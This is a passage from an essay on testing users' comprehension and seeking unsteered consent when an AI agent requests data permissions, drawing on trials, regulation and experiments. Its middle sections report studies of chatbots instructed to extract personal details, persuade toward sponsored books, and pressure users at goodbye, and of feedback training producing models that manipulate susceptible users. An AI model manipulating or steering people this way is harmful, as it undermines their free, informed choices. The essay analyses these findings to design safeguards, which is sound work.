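| The medicine has a very small chance of damaging my liver (true) | 81% | 45% |

About 410 people said they could not refuse to continue. Only 342 failed the quiz at first, and 18 had no recorded score, so at least 40 people must have passed while getting this question wrong. A right answer about chest X-rays does not make up for a volunteer's mistaken belief that she cannot leave.

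Under rules set by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a firm that promotes cryptoassets to the public may not process the resulting order until it has assessed whether the customer understands the risks. Most firms do this with an online quiz. The FCA reviewed a sample of these quizzes in *Assessing firms’ compliance with ‘back end’ cryptoasset financial promotions rules* (2024). It sets no pass mark, but it recommends "key" questions that customers must answer correctly whatever their total score. It also found quizzes that gave the answers away. In one, the right option was always much longer than the wrong ones, and in others "all of the above" was correct whenever it appeared.

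Key questions suit the budgeting assistant. Six of its eleven key points describe what the user is permitting: training, reading by staff, storage after deletion, memory, sharing with other companies, and access to the bank account. A user should have to get all six right. The other five, such as the chance that the company will be sold, also matter, but the agent can correct a mistake about them and move on.

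With one four-option question on each of the six points, a user who doesn't understand one of them could still pass a quarter of the time by guessing. A second question on the same point would cut that to one time in sixteen. Twelve questions are more than most people will tolerate, so the provider could keep the second question for points where a mistake would do the most harm, such as payments from the bank account. A user who gets one question wrong should hear only that point again and answer a new question about it. The provider can then be strict, because a false failure takes only a minute to correct.

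### When the question itself is wrong

The 45% in the last row of the table has an odd history. After the analysis had begun, the researchers suspected that four of the Setswana questions were faulty. They asked eight people fluent in both languages, who had no part in the trial, to translate the questions back into English. All eight agreed that the statement about a small risk to the liver had become "This medication will help protect my liver." Under the original answer key, volunteers gained a point for agreeing with this false statement and lost one for disagreeing. When Chaisson and colleagues re-marked the answers, they found that 54% of those who took the quiz in Setswana had agreed that the drug would protect their liver.

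Five of the eight also read "sugar pill" as "diabetes pill", because everyday Setswana uses the same word for sugar and diabetes. The others disagreed, so the researchers did not change those marks. They point out that the context should have helped, since the trial had nothing to do with diabetes, and that many people who took the quiz in English also got the placebo questions wrong.

The faults may help explain why people who took the first quiz in English had about three times the odds of passing, even after controlling for schooling. Setswana was the mother tongue of more than 90% of participants, so many of those who did better were taking the quiz in a second language.

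An agent that works in fifty languages could repeat such an error fifty times, and a model that translates its questions live could make a new one in each conversation. A provider could check for this in five steps:

1. Fix the wording of every question and answer in each language before launch, so that the agent reads out approved text.
2. Have two people who have not seen the original translate each question back, and have them choose the right answer after reading the terms in that language. Their answers would expose a reversed key like the one about the liver.
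3. Ask several ordinary speakers to explain each question in their own words. One of them would probably mention diabetes.
4. After launch, compare how often users answer each question correctly in each language, and withdraw any question with an unusual gap until someone has reviewed it.
5. When a fault turns up, re-mark the old answers and go back to the users it affected.

The third and fourth steps catch different errors. Even with the faulty answer key, 81% of English answers about the liver were marked correct, compared with 54% of Setswana answers. This was the widest gap of any question in the quiz, and a weekly comparison would have flagged it. But scores on the sugar-pill questions were almost the same in both languages, so only a Setswana speaker could have found the fault there.

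Software can do a first round of back-translation cheaply, but a model that mistranslated a word may repeat the mistake when translating back, so a different model should do the back-translation. People should also check the six essential points. If the provider can't find anyone to check them in a language, it shouldn't rely on the test in that language.

### After a wrong answer

When users fail, the easiest response is to explain again, as in teach-back. Researchers call this "teach-to-goal" when they repeat it until the person answers every question correctly. In *Use of a modified informed consent process among vulnerable patients* (2006), 204 American patients aged 50 or over, 40% of whom had limited literacy, heard a simple consent form read aloud and answered seven questions about it. Only 28% got them all right the first time, but 80% had done so after the second round and 98% by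 the end. Ahalt, Sudore and colleagues report a similar result in *“Teach-to-Goal” to Better Assess Informed Consent Comprehension among Incarcerated Clinical Research Participants* (2017), which used nine questions with 129 older people in jail. There, 46% needed one round to get everything right, 44% needed two and 7% needed three. The researchers excluded the four people who never did.

Repeated explanation can turn into coaching. The FCA's *COBS 4.12A Promotion of restricted mass market investments* allows a firm to tell a customer who fails which topics to study, but not which answers were wrong. The next attempt must use different questions, and after a second failure the customer must wait at least 24 hours before trying again. The firm may mention that another attempt is possible but should not encourage one. An agent seeking consent has a different aim, which is for the user to understand,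 so it should correct mistakes openly. It should still use different questions on the next attempt.

If users can retake a test without limit, they can pass by guessing. Someone who knows 8 of the 20 Botswana answers and keeps guessing the rest has a 73% chance of passing within six attempts. *Formative Evaluation of Participant Experience With Mobile eConsent* (Doerr, Truong and colleagues, 2017) studied mPower, an American phone app for research on Parkinson's disease. Its users had to get all five questions right, but could start again as often as they liked. Comments from some of those who enrolled still showed misunderstandings. One asked whether the app's exercises helped with Parkinson's, which they were never meant to do. Another asked whether a break of a couple of months was "permissible", although two of the five questions concerned the freedom to skip tasks or leave. Because people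 chose whether to comment, the comments don't show how common such mistakes were.

If a user still fails after two explanations, the agent could pass them to a member of staff, who can find out why. If 2% of a million users needed a ten-minute call, that would take about 3,300 hours, or roughly two full-time employees for a year. More users would probably need a call, since the 98% came from trained staff reading to patients who had agreed to take part. Users would also have to wait, and some would give up.

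A third possibility is to offer the service in a form that needs less consent. The budgeting assistant could work from figures the user types in, with training, memory and the bank connection switched off, and delete the chat at the end of the session. The user would then need to understand only a few points, such as that the assistant can be wrong. *The mPower study, Parkinson disease mobile data collected using ResearchKit* describes a study that offered a narrower option. Participants had to choose between sharing their data with the study team and its partners and sharing it with qualified researchers worldwide. A reduced service costs the provider money to build and gives it less data, so the provider has a reason to explain its terms well, but also a reason to mark generously.

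Refusing a user altogether is the last resort. It is right when no reduced version can be offered, as with a drug trial or an agent that only makes payments. Refusing someone a budgeting app would punish them for the company's unclear explanation.

Some designers let people continue after a wrong answer. In *The feasibility of using Apple's ResearchKit for recruitment and data collection*, an app showed participants the right answer and then asked them to agree. For some other investments, the FCA's *COBS 10 Appropriateness (for non-advised services)* requires a firm to warn a customer who seems to lack the necessary knowledge, but then lets the firm decide whether to go ahead. This respects an adult who wants to take a risk. But a warning doesn't correct a misunderstanding, and someone who has misunderstood what she is permitting hasn't consented to it.

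### Whom the test shuts out

People with little schooling will be the most likely to miss any pass mark. In Botswana, 73% of volunteers with no formal education passed at the first attempt, compared with 89% of those with education beyond secondary school. Lindegger and colleagues note that true-or-false and multiple-choice tests are hard for people who have rarely taken one. In *Mobility-Based Smartphone Digital Phenotypes for Unobtrusively Capturing Everyday Cognition*, 37 older Americans took a ten-question consent quiz. Scores rose with education, and Black participants scored lower than white ones even after adjusting for schooling. A provider that turned away everyone who failed would deny its service to people who may need help with a budget more than most.

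But the gap narrows considerably when the explanation improves. In the Ethiopian trial, *Cluster randomized trial assessing the effects of rapid ethical assessment*, 77.6% of people scored half marks or less after the ordinary consent process, but only 8.8% did after the one adapted to the community. The second group also lost fewer people to follow-up, 14.3% compared with 29.8%. If one group of users fails more often, the provider should therefore first check whether its explanation is at fault.

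Admitting people who have misunderstood is also unfair to them, since they take on risks that better-educated users knew about and could avoid. In the jail and Botswana studies, only a few people remained shut out after a second or third attempt, but the objection still holds for them. Ahalt and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out four people may have left too few with dementia in their study. The objection also applies to the extra time, because patients with low literacy needed more rounds in the 2006 study, and app users can quit at any point. The reduced service answers most of this objection, provided people can choose it without failing first.

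### Children

An eleven-year-old may answer every question about the budgeting assistant correctly, but her consent often won't be legally valid. In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires verifiable consent from a parent before a service collects personal data from a child under 13. According to the law firm Davis Polk, this covers services directed at children and services whose operators actually know they are collecting children's data. Under Article 8 of the GDPR, a child can consent to an online service's use of her data from the age of 16, or from a lower age set by her country, which can't be below 13.

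An amended COPPA rule has applied in full since 22 April 2026. According to Akin Gump's *New COPPA Obligations for AI Technologies Collecting Data from Children* (2025), a company needs separate parental consent before disclosing a child's data to train AI. The rule also covers voiceprints and forbids companies from keeping children's data indefinitely. Finnegan, another law firm, says a single consent for both collecting the data and passing it to third parties is no longer enough.

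A provider that doesn't know a user's age can't tell which rules apply. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) describes a Californian law, signed in September 2026, that requires chatbot operators either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for minors. In October, New York's governor signed a law that bans certain chatbot features for users under 18, such as pretending to be human, with civil penalties of up to $25,000 (Xinhua, *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots*, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, providers will have to offer several ways of checking age, including at least one that doesn't need a government identity document, and delete the age data afterwards.

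Age checks come before the comprehension test, and an agent should not treat good answers as evidence that the user is an adult. If it learns during the conversation that the user is eleven, it should stop and ask for a parent. The parent then has to understand the key points, but the child should hear them too. Researchers ask children for "assent", their own agreement alongside the parent's permission, and there is at least as much reason to ask for it in an app that a child will use every day.

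### Adults whose capacity is in doubt

England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that everyone over 16 has capacity unless someone establishes otherwise. People can be treated as unable to decide only after all practicable steps to help them have failed. They lack capacity for a particular decision if, because of an impairment of the mind or brain, they cannot understand, retain or weigh the relevant information, or cannot communicate a choice. So someone may be able to decide about using a reminder service but not about connecting a bank account.

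Failing a quiz does not establish any of this, because a user may fail when she is tired, has a bad translation or is cooking dinner. Passing doesn't settle it either. Among the 37 older Americans, scores had no association with cognitive status, although an association could easily go undetected in so small a group.

Researchers who expect impaired volunteers combine teaching with a separate assessment. *Protocol for combined N-of-1 trials to assess cerebellar neurostimulation for movement disorders*, the plan for a study of brain stimulation in cerebral palsy, has staff presume that adults have the capacity to consent and formally assess it when in doubt. If someone can't show that they understand after several attempts, staff ask a surrogate for consent. In *Engaging English- and Spanish-speaking older adults with and without possible cognitive impairment*, staff read a simple form aloud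 and repeat any parts a person missed until that person understands them.

An agent can repeat its explanation to a user but should not assess his capacity to consent. If it notices that he has asked the same question four times, or has forgotten between messages that it is asking for permission, it should leave the risky settings off and ask whether he would like someone he trusts to join the conversation or a member of staff to call. A helper may decide for him only with legal authority, such as a power of attorney that covers the decision. The agent should avoid recording that he "lacks capacity", because that would be a sensitive medical guess by software and could be passed on to other services.

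### When to ask again

Most of the Botswana volunteers passed the quiz at enrolment, but many later forgot what they knew. From late 2006 the researchers repeated the quiz every six months. On the first repeat, which some people took only after two years, 63% passed. Nurses went over the mistakes each time, and the pass rate rose to 72% and then 76% on the next two quizzes. Some of this improvement may be because people got used to the questions, or because those who had understood less left the study.

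Providers can learn more from which facts people forgot than from how much they forgot. By the second quiz, the odds that a participant knew the drug could cause nausea had fallen to 0.3 times their level at enrolment, while the odds of knowing that each visit involved a urine sample had risen to 3.4 times their earlier level. People had been giving the samples at clinic visits, whereas many had probably never felt sick. Users of the budgeting assistant will likewise learn from experience that it remembers earlier chats. They won't see a contractor reading a chat or a deleted chat still stored on a server, so the agent should remind them of those points first.

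Forgetting does not cancel a consent that was sound when the person gave it. Under the Mental Capacity Act, someone who can retain the information for only a short time may still be able to decide. But an assistant keeps collecting new chats every day under the original consent, unlike a surgeon, who relies on a patient's consent for a single operation. *Understanding and retention of the informed consent process among parents*, a study in northern Ghana, treats consent as a continuing process for this reason. The European Data Protection Board recommends refreshing consent at appropriate intervals but doesn't specify their length. The Gambian volunteers had lost half their score within an estimated 41 to 67 days, which suggests a first reminder after about six weeks, and yearly reminders might follow.

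In Botswana, nobody had to leave the trial for failing a later quiz. The agent can follow that example by explaining the forgotten point and asking whether the user wants to continue. If he ignores the reminder, the provider should not treat his silence as renewed consent. The provider could let the bank connection lapse and turn training off until he answers.

When the terms change, the agent should ask for consent again, even if the user remembers the old ones. Under the Board's guidelines, consent is no longer valid once the use of the data has changed considerably. The Toy Association's *Updated COPPA Rule Requirements Take Effect April 22* (2026) notes that American companies still need new parental consent for "material" changes. The agent should explain and test only what has changed, since a user who has to sit through all eleven points again will click past the new one.

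A new capability calls for the same treatment, even if the wording of the terms already allows it. One of the firms the FCA reviewed had separate tests for two kinds of cryptoasset and let customers buy only the kind whose test they had passed. If the budgeting assistant is later able to pay bills as well as read transactions, it can ask about payments when the user first wants to make one, since he will have a real bill in front of him and a reason to listen.

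Users should be able to withdraw without passing any test of understanding. In Botswana, 176 participants withdrew from the trial over the three years, but at every stage some of those who stayed did not recognise that they could withdraw, so each reminder should explain how. If a user types "stop looking at my bank account", the agent should disconnect it at once, confirm that it has done so, and only then explain what it can't undo, such as training that has already happened. Asking whether she understands the consequences would make leaving harder than joining, which the GDPR forbids. If she might mean only one of two accounts, the agent can disconnect both and ask which one she wants reconnected.

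## Asking for the decision without steering it

Even after a user has shown that she understands the terms, the way the agent asks for her decision can push her toward an answer. Suppose the budgeting assistant has explained its bank connection to Maya, and she has answered its questions correctly. It could then ask, "Do you want to connect your bank account?" or "Shall we connect your bank account, so you don't get hit by another overdraft fee?" The second question contains nothing false and gives Maya no new facts, but it plays on a worry she mentioned ten minutes earlier.

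### Explanation, persuasion and steering

Steering is pushing a person towards one answer with anything other than relevant, accurate information. An explanation gives people what they need to decide, and its content doesn't depend on which answer the company hopes for. Honest persuasion argues for one answer, but openly and with true facts that bear on the choice. "If you let us train on your chats, later versions should read bank statements better" is honest persuasion, provided the company has grounds for saying it and Maya knows that the company would like her to agree. "Most people say yes" is steering even when it is true. Most people accept terms without reading them, so she can't learn anything about the terms from their choice.

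A true fact can also mislead when the agent picks it for its effect and leaves out the facts on the other side, as in the overdraft question. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* cite a consumer law ruling that even accurate information may be misleading if a trader presents it in a way that distorts the customer's decision. The guidelines describe persuasion as open about its aims and respectful of people's ability to weigh the information for themselves. Manipulation mostly relies on hidden techniques and often exploits psychological weaknesses.

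A provider can check any sentence in its agent's script by asking whether an adviser with nothing to gain from either answer would say it at that point in the conversation. Such an adviser might well tell Maya about overdraft fees, along with the company's access to every transaction, but would not mention the fees in the question itself.

### What an agent can do that a form cannot

A consent form is the same for everyone, but an agent chooses its words for each person, often after that person has mentioned a debt, a divorce or a fear of fraud. When the agent asks on its provider's behalf, the provider benefits if the person agrees and also controls how the agent uses what the person has said.

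The agent may learn to exploit such worries without anyone telling it to, because companies train models partly on how users react. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes experiments that trained models on feedback from simulated users. The results suggest that even if only a tiny fraction of users respond well to manipulation, training can produce a model that manipulates those users in particular. If a provider rewarded its agent whenever users agreed, the same process could teach the agent to pressure the users who give in. The provider might not notice this in its average figures, since the agent would treat everyone else properly.

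A provider can get a milder version of this without training anything. If it tries ten wordings of its request and keeps the one that most people accept, it will end up with one that steers people whenever steering gets more acceptances than plain wording.

### Chatbots built to extract personal information

The closest evidence on how this might work in practice comes from *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025). The researchers randomly assigned 502 adults who had used chatbots before to one of 12 chatbots, which combined three openly available language models with four sets of instructions. One set was the model's ordinary default. The other three told the chatbot to collect personal details by asking outright, by helping first and then asking, or by being sympathetic and supportive. Participants thought they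 were trying out a chatbot. They learned the real purpose afterwards and could then withdraw their data.

The default chatbots collected almost no personal details, and the other three kinds collected significantly more. The chatbots that asked outright and those that helped first collected similar amounts, and the sympathetic ones collected less. The researchers' test statistic implies that the instructions explain about 44% of the variation in participants' rankings by how much they disclosed, a large effect. Zhan and colleagues also tried an ordinary web form that asked for personal details in return for a more personalised chat. Only 24% of people gave any details on the form, and 6% answered every question. With the extracting chatbots, more than 90% disclosed something and more than 80% answered every request.

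People rated the direct and help-first chatbots, which collected the most information, as riskier and thought they asked for too much. One participant felt "like I was being interrogated". Many gave false details. The researchers could confirm 40 cases by comparing conversations with participants' records on the recruitment website. Of these people, 33 had talked to the direct or help-first chatbots, four to the sympathetic ones and three to the default ones. People trusted the sympathetic chatbots about as much as the default ones and found their questions about as relevant, although a few thought their stories inauthentic.

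The paper calls the sympathetic approach the most effective, although that approach collected less information than the other two. This judgment makes sense if the aim is to get true information from people who suspect nothing. But the result is also more worrying for consent, because users who suspect nothing have little reason to refuse or to withdraw later.

Random assignment and the size of the effect make this good evidence that a chatbot's manner changes what people disclose. But the chatbots asked for facts, not for permission to use those facts. Participants may also have relied on the university to protect them, and each had only one conversation. The largest of the three models collected the most information, so newer models might collect even more. However, people complained more often that the largest model asked for too much.

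### Purchases, politics and goodbyes

Shopping is a closer parallel to a company that wants a particular answer. In Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2,012 people who often read e-books each chose one to receive after the study. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. The table also gives a detection score, which is the percentage of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored. People who noticed no promotion scored zero.

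| How people chose | Picked a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Results did not differ significantly among the five leading models used as the chatbot. Labeling the sponsored books did not significantly reduce the effect of persuasion, so an agent that discloses "we benefit if you agree" may still steer users. Afterwards, people could keep their book or take a dollar, and about a third kept the book. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, that share fell by about five percentage points in the three groups that had faced persuasion. Most people who had kept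 their book did not change their minds, which suggests that telling users about the steering afterwards would do little to undo it.

Models can also change political views, which are harder to shift than a choice of book. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. AI shifted opinions on British policy questions by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had chatted about something non-political. Champion debaters, who had researched the topics and could win cash prizes, shifted them by 8.3 points. In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while talking with a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence.

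Much of the AI's advantage came from writing more, faster. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it was only as persuasive as debaters who had practised against it. People were also poor at telling when their partner had made things up. Their suspicions were almost unrelated to the share of false claims they had heard.

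Allen and colleagues propose that a model asking for consent should be no more persuasive than a person. A model writing in its default style would probably break that rule even without being told to persuade, because models tend to write long, fluent answers full of facts.

The shift in opinion also shrank, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the effect on a new decision about donating had disappeared after about four and a half months. That is reassuring about opinions, but a permission stays in force after the persuasion wears off. An agent might talk someone into giving it access to her bank account, and the company could go on reading her transactions months after her enthusiasm has faded.

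Companion apps pressure people through emotion rather than argument. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model play a user in six popular apps. It chatted briefly with a companion and then said goodbye, 200 times in each app. Five of the apps answered with emotional pressure, such as guilt or a hint that the user would miss something, 37.4% of the time on average, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, never did this.

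The researchers then tested such replies on 1,161 adults who had chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and said goodbye when asked to. People sent an average of 0.23 more messages after a neutral reply, compared with 3.6 after "before you go, I want to say one more thing". All five kinds of pressure kept people talking longer, and curiosity and anger explained this better than enjoyment did. Among a sample of those who kept talking, 75.4% repeated that they wanted to leave and 42.8% answered politely, some reassuring the chatbot. The goodbyes were scripted, so the experiment can't show how people behave when they have somewhere else to be.

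### What carries over to consent

Nobody appears to have randomly assigned people to a neutral or a steering agent that asks for a real permission, then measured what they accepted, what they understood and whether they later regretted it. That experiment would settle the matter. Leschanowsky and colleagues showed that the speed of a recorded "Accept" or "Decline" can shift answers, but their participants were responding to a recording about an imaginary app.

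Until someone tests this directly, the purchase results are probably the best guide to optional permissions, such as allowing training on user data or connecting a bank account. Few users have firm views on these decisions, as with a choice between two unfamiliar books, and the company prefers one answer. The political results are a weaker guide because people already have opinions about immigration or taxes. Steering may hardly matter on an ordinary "accept to continue" screen, since nearly all of Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch's students accepted a fictitious social network's terms without any persuasion.

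### Six borderline cases

An agent that mentions the benefits first is not necessarily steering, since every explanation has to start somewhere. In the book experiment, listing sponsored books first without praising them made no significant difference compared with the search page. An agent is steering if it holds back the drawbacks until after it has asked for the decision, or if it describes the benefits vividly ("never worry about bills again") and the drawbacks in legal terms ("subject to our data practices").

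Warmth is harder to judge. A friendly agent makes it easier to ask a question that feels stupid, and Rumi, the consent chatbot that Xiao and colleagues tested, raised both trust and comprehension. But Zhan and colleagues' sympathetic chatbots used the same manner to lower people's guard. The agent's warmth should not depend on the answer. If it is as kind to Maya after a no as after a yes, it isn't using kindness as a reward, but if it says "Great choice!" after a yes or "Oh, that's a shame" after a no, it is steering her.

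An agent may sometimes need to say more than "OK" when a user refuses. If Maya says, "No, I don't want you moving my money", and the agent has asked only to read her transactions, the agent should correct the mistake and let her answer again. If she simply says no, asking "Are you sure?" gives her no new information and makes her refuse twice. The farewell experiment suggests that many people will also feel they owe a polite explanation. The agent should ask again only if the terms change or Maya tries to do something that needs the permission.

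Frightening pictures, like those in the Lahore study, can steer people to refuse. A picture of a lender harassing a borrower's relatives is relevant if the app's lender does that, but misleading otherwise. Fear can also push people to agree. "Without the bank connection, I can't warn you about fraud" may be true but misleading if Maya's bank already sends her fraud alerts.

Coaching users through the comprehension test can make uninformed consent count as informed, though it doesn't quite fit the definition of steering because the information is accurate. If the agent tells Daniel, "Just remember, the answer is ninety days", he can pass without understanding that the ninety days apply to the bank statement he is about to paste.

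The last case is an agent that truthfully says, "If you don't accept, you can't use the service." Users need to know this if the service really can't work without the permission, as when a payment agent needs access to an account to pay a bill. But a budgeting assistant can add up Maya's spending without training on her chats. By requiring her to allow the training anyway, the provider penalizes refusal, and the agent is steering her however politely it tells her so. Jaggi and colleagues' health assistant penalizes refusal in the same way.

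### The law in Europe

The EU's AI Act bans some manipulative AI. According to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the ban has been in force since 2 February 2025, and the Commission's non-binding guidelines set four conditions for a breach. Someone must put an AI system on the market or use it. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These must have the aim or effect of seriously impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently than they otherwise would. The result must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The maximum fine is €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

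A provider can break this rule without meaning to. The guidelines extend the ban to techniques that a system picked up in training, including by gaming human feedback, although a provider that took suitable precautions may escape liability for incidental behaviour. But most of the steering discussed in this section falls outside the ban because of the fourth condition, significant harm. Talking Maya into letting a company train on her budgeting chats is unlikely to meet that condition, though talking a confused pensioner into giving an agent control of his savings could.

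Other laws still apply below that threshold, including the EU's consumer law on unfair commercial practices, which does not require significant harm. The Digital Services Act forbids online platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, but it excludes practices that consumer law or the GDPR already covers, and many chatbots are not platforms. The GDPR therefore matters most for consent to the use of data. In 2023 the European Data Protection Board issued guidelines on deceptive design in social media, which give repeated prompting and "emotional steering" as examples.

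The GDPR also limits when a company can demand consent as a condition of its service. In July 2023, in a case brought by Meta, the European Court of Justice ruled that users must be free to refuse data uses that the service doesn't need, without having to give up the service entirely. The company may have to offer an equivalent version without those uses, if necessary for an appropriate fee. The court treated Meta's dominance in social networking as one factor in deciding whether consent was free, so a small budgeting app might have more latitude. The European Commission went further under the Digital Markets Act, which covers only the largest platforms. In April 2025 it fined Meta €200 million for making people choose between consenting to personalised advertising and paying for a subscription, without offering an equivalent service that used less of their data.

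### The law in the United States

American federal law has no general rule on consent to data use, so much depends on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. Its largest recent case on deceptive design ended in September 2025, when Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle charges that it had enrolled people in Prime without their clear consent and made it hard to cancel. Two months earlier, a federal appeals court had struck down an FTC rule, on procedural grounds, that would have required companies to make cancelling as easy as signing up.

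The FTC's AI cases have mostly been about false advertising. In August 2026, the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 in total. The charges concerned deceptive claims about an "Active Listening" AI marketing service, not the design of a request.

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement that uses the word "steer" in another sense. PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that the agency asked for public comment. According to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*, the statement is aimed mainly at companies that alter their models' answers to comply with state laws such as Colorado's. The theory is that consumers expect a helpful AI system to give accurate answers, so a company that secretly directs the answers towards some other goal is probably deceiving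 them. A company that gives its agent hidden instructions to get users to accept would seem to fit that description.

In Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), Keith Fentonmiller objects that the proposal identifies no deceived consumer and that what the proposal labels steering is editing, which the First Amendment protects. His objection is strong for a chatbot's opinions about politics or religion, but weaker when a company asks a customer for her bank data, which is closer to a sale than to publishing. The proposal has a different weakness for consent. A company could avoid liability by clearly disclosing its other goals, but disclosure hardly changed what people chose in Salvi and colleagues' experiment.

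Some states go further. Under California's privacy law, for example, agreement obtained through "dark patterns" (manipulative design) does not count as consent. The state's regulations also require that choosing the more private option take no longer than choosing the less private one.

### Four safeguards

The simplest protection is to fix the wording of the request so that the agent can't improvise. For the bank connection, it could be: "Do you want us to be able to read the transactions in your bank account? You can say yes or no. If you say no, you can type in your figures instead." If Maya asks a question, the agent answers it and then repeats the request word for word.

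Fixed wording would have prevented the overdraft question, but it can't undo steering from earlier in the conversation, when the agent explained the terms in its own words. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that limiting message length would reduce that steering, but only partly, since an AI held to short, slow messages still matched expert debaters. The fixed text can also be biased, as in CloudTalk's "required update". A provider can test it by randomly varying the order of "yes" and "no" and trying a second version written by a consumer group. If the share of users who accept changes much, the order or wording is influencing some of their decisions.

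Accepting and refusing should also take equal effort. Each should take one word or one tap, the two options should be the same size on the screen, and a refusal shouldn't need an extra confirmation. A provider can check this by counting the steps and timing a few people told to accept and a few told to refuse. A refusal should also last as long as an acceptance, so a company that treats a yes as good for a year shouldn't ask again a week after a no.

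The comprehension test makes it harder to ask neutrally, because users have to pass it before saying yes but can say no at any time. This difference is justified, since nobody needs to understand the terms to turn them down, but some people will refuse just to skip the questions. The agent can let them postpone the decision and continue with the permission switched off.

The provider should also avoid rewarding staff or the agent for acceptances. It can leave acceptance rates out of staff bonuses and the agent's training data, and choose between wordings by how well people understand them. This safeguard deals most directly with the cause of steering, but outsiders can't easily see whether a company has adopted it. Indirect rewards are also hard to remove. If the provider trains its agent to keep users satisfied or subscribed, and users with connected bank accounts stay longer, the agent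 may still learn to steer users towards connecting their accounts. To check for this, the provider can test each new version of the agent on the same simulated users before release. If more of them accept although the terms haven't changed, someone should read the conversations.

Simulated users may not give in to pressure when real people would, so a test that finds no steering is only mildly reassuring. The company will also still want the data, whatever it rewards the agent for.

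That is the argument for a separate agent on the user's side, an idea Xiao and colleagues suggested. Maya's own assistant could point out what the provider's agent omitted and warn her when a question exploits something she said earlier. Few of the book buyers noticed the steering, so software might well catch what people miss.

But Maya's assistant has a provider too, which may be a rival that wants to keep her data itself, or the same company under another name. The assistant would learn her worries, as the first agent did, and could steer her towards saying no. She would also have to accept its terms before it could advise her on anyone else's, so someone would first have to ask for that consent fairly. An assistant from a consumer group or a public body would have fewer conflicts of interest, though somebody would have to pay for it.

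Nobody seems to have tested whether such an assistant improves people's decisions. Providers can still make one easier to use by publishing their key points and the exact wording of their requests, so that any assistant or friend can check them before Maya answers.

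## Auditing whether users understood

When Maya accepts the bank connection, the budgeting assistant might log "User said yes, 9 of 10 correct." The company will want to rely on this record if a regulator asks about her, because the GDPR requires it to prove that she consented. But the record is weak evidence, because the company's own software explained the terms, asked the questions, marked the answers and stored the result, and the company benefits from a high mark. Some of Maya's correct answers may repeat what the agent had just told her. The log also leaves out people who gave up halfway, and confused people are probably more likely to give up.

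The log can be wrong even if the company has not cheated. If the model that marks users' answers is too generous, users will seem to have understood more than they did, and nobody can discover the error by reading the log. Someone outside the company therefore has to do a comprehension audit, which means asking a sample of users what they think they agreed to.

### Asking a sample of users again

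Conversational agents have no standard audit procedure, but the studies of trial participants suggest one:

1. The auditor gets a list of everyone the agent asked for consent during a given period, including those who refused or left, and draws names at random. The company should not know in advance whom the auditor will pick, or it could handle those conversations with special care.
2. Within a day or two, the auditor contacts each person and asks an open question about each key point, plus one or two cases that the agent has not used. Asking within minutes would mostly pick up phrases the agent had just corrected. Asking after two months would measure memory, since the Gambian volunteers had lost about half their score by then.
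3. Two people mark each answer against written criteria, without knowing what mark the agent gave or whether the person accepted. The auditor records how often the two disagree.
4. The auditor reports the results separately by language, age and schooling. It asks for these details itself, so that the company doesn't have to collect them.
5. The auditor publishes the result, good or bad, with the questions, the dates, the version of the agent and the number of people who declined to take part.

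Including people who refused lets an audit compare their understanding with that of people who accepted. If those who refused understood the terms much better, people may be accepting because they are confused. If those who refused understood less, the explanation may be frightening people away from something harmless.

Someone who has just refused a company's data terms may not want a stranger to call about the terms. The agent can use fixed wording to ask every user, whether they accepted or refused, if an auditor may ask them a few questions. If a user doesn't want to leave a phone number, the agent can open the auditor's own web page immediately, though the user will then answer sooner than is ideal.

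### How many people to ask

The calculations here and under the next heading are illustrations with invented figures. Suppose the auditor expects about 70% of users to understand the terms and wants to measure this within 3 percentage points at 95% confidence. If n people take part and a share p of them understand, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). Setting the margin to 0.03 and solving for n gives:

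n = 1.96² × 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 897

The audit needs about 900 people for a margin of 3 points, whether the company has a hundred thousand users or ten million. But that margin applies only to the group as a whole. If 100 of the 900 speak Urdu, the margin for Urdu speakers is about 9 points. Measuring each of five languages to within 3 points would take 4,500 people. An auditor with less money could interview 200 people in each language and accept a margin of about 6 points, which would still expose an error as large as the reversed liver question in Botswana.

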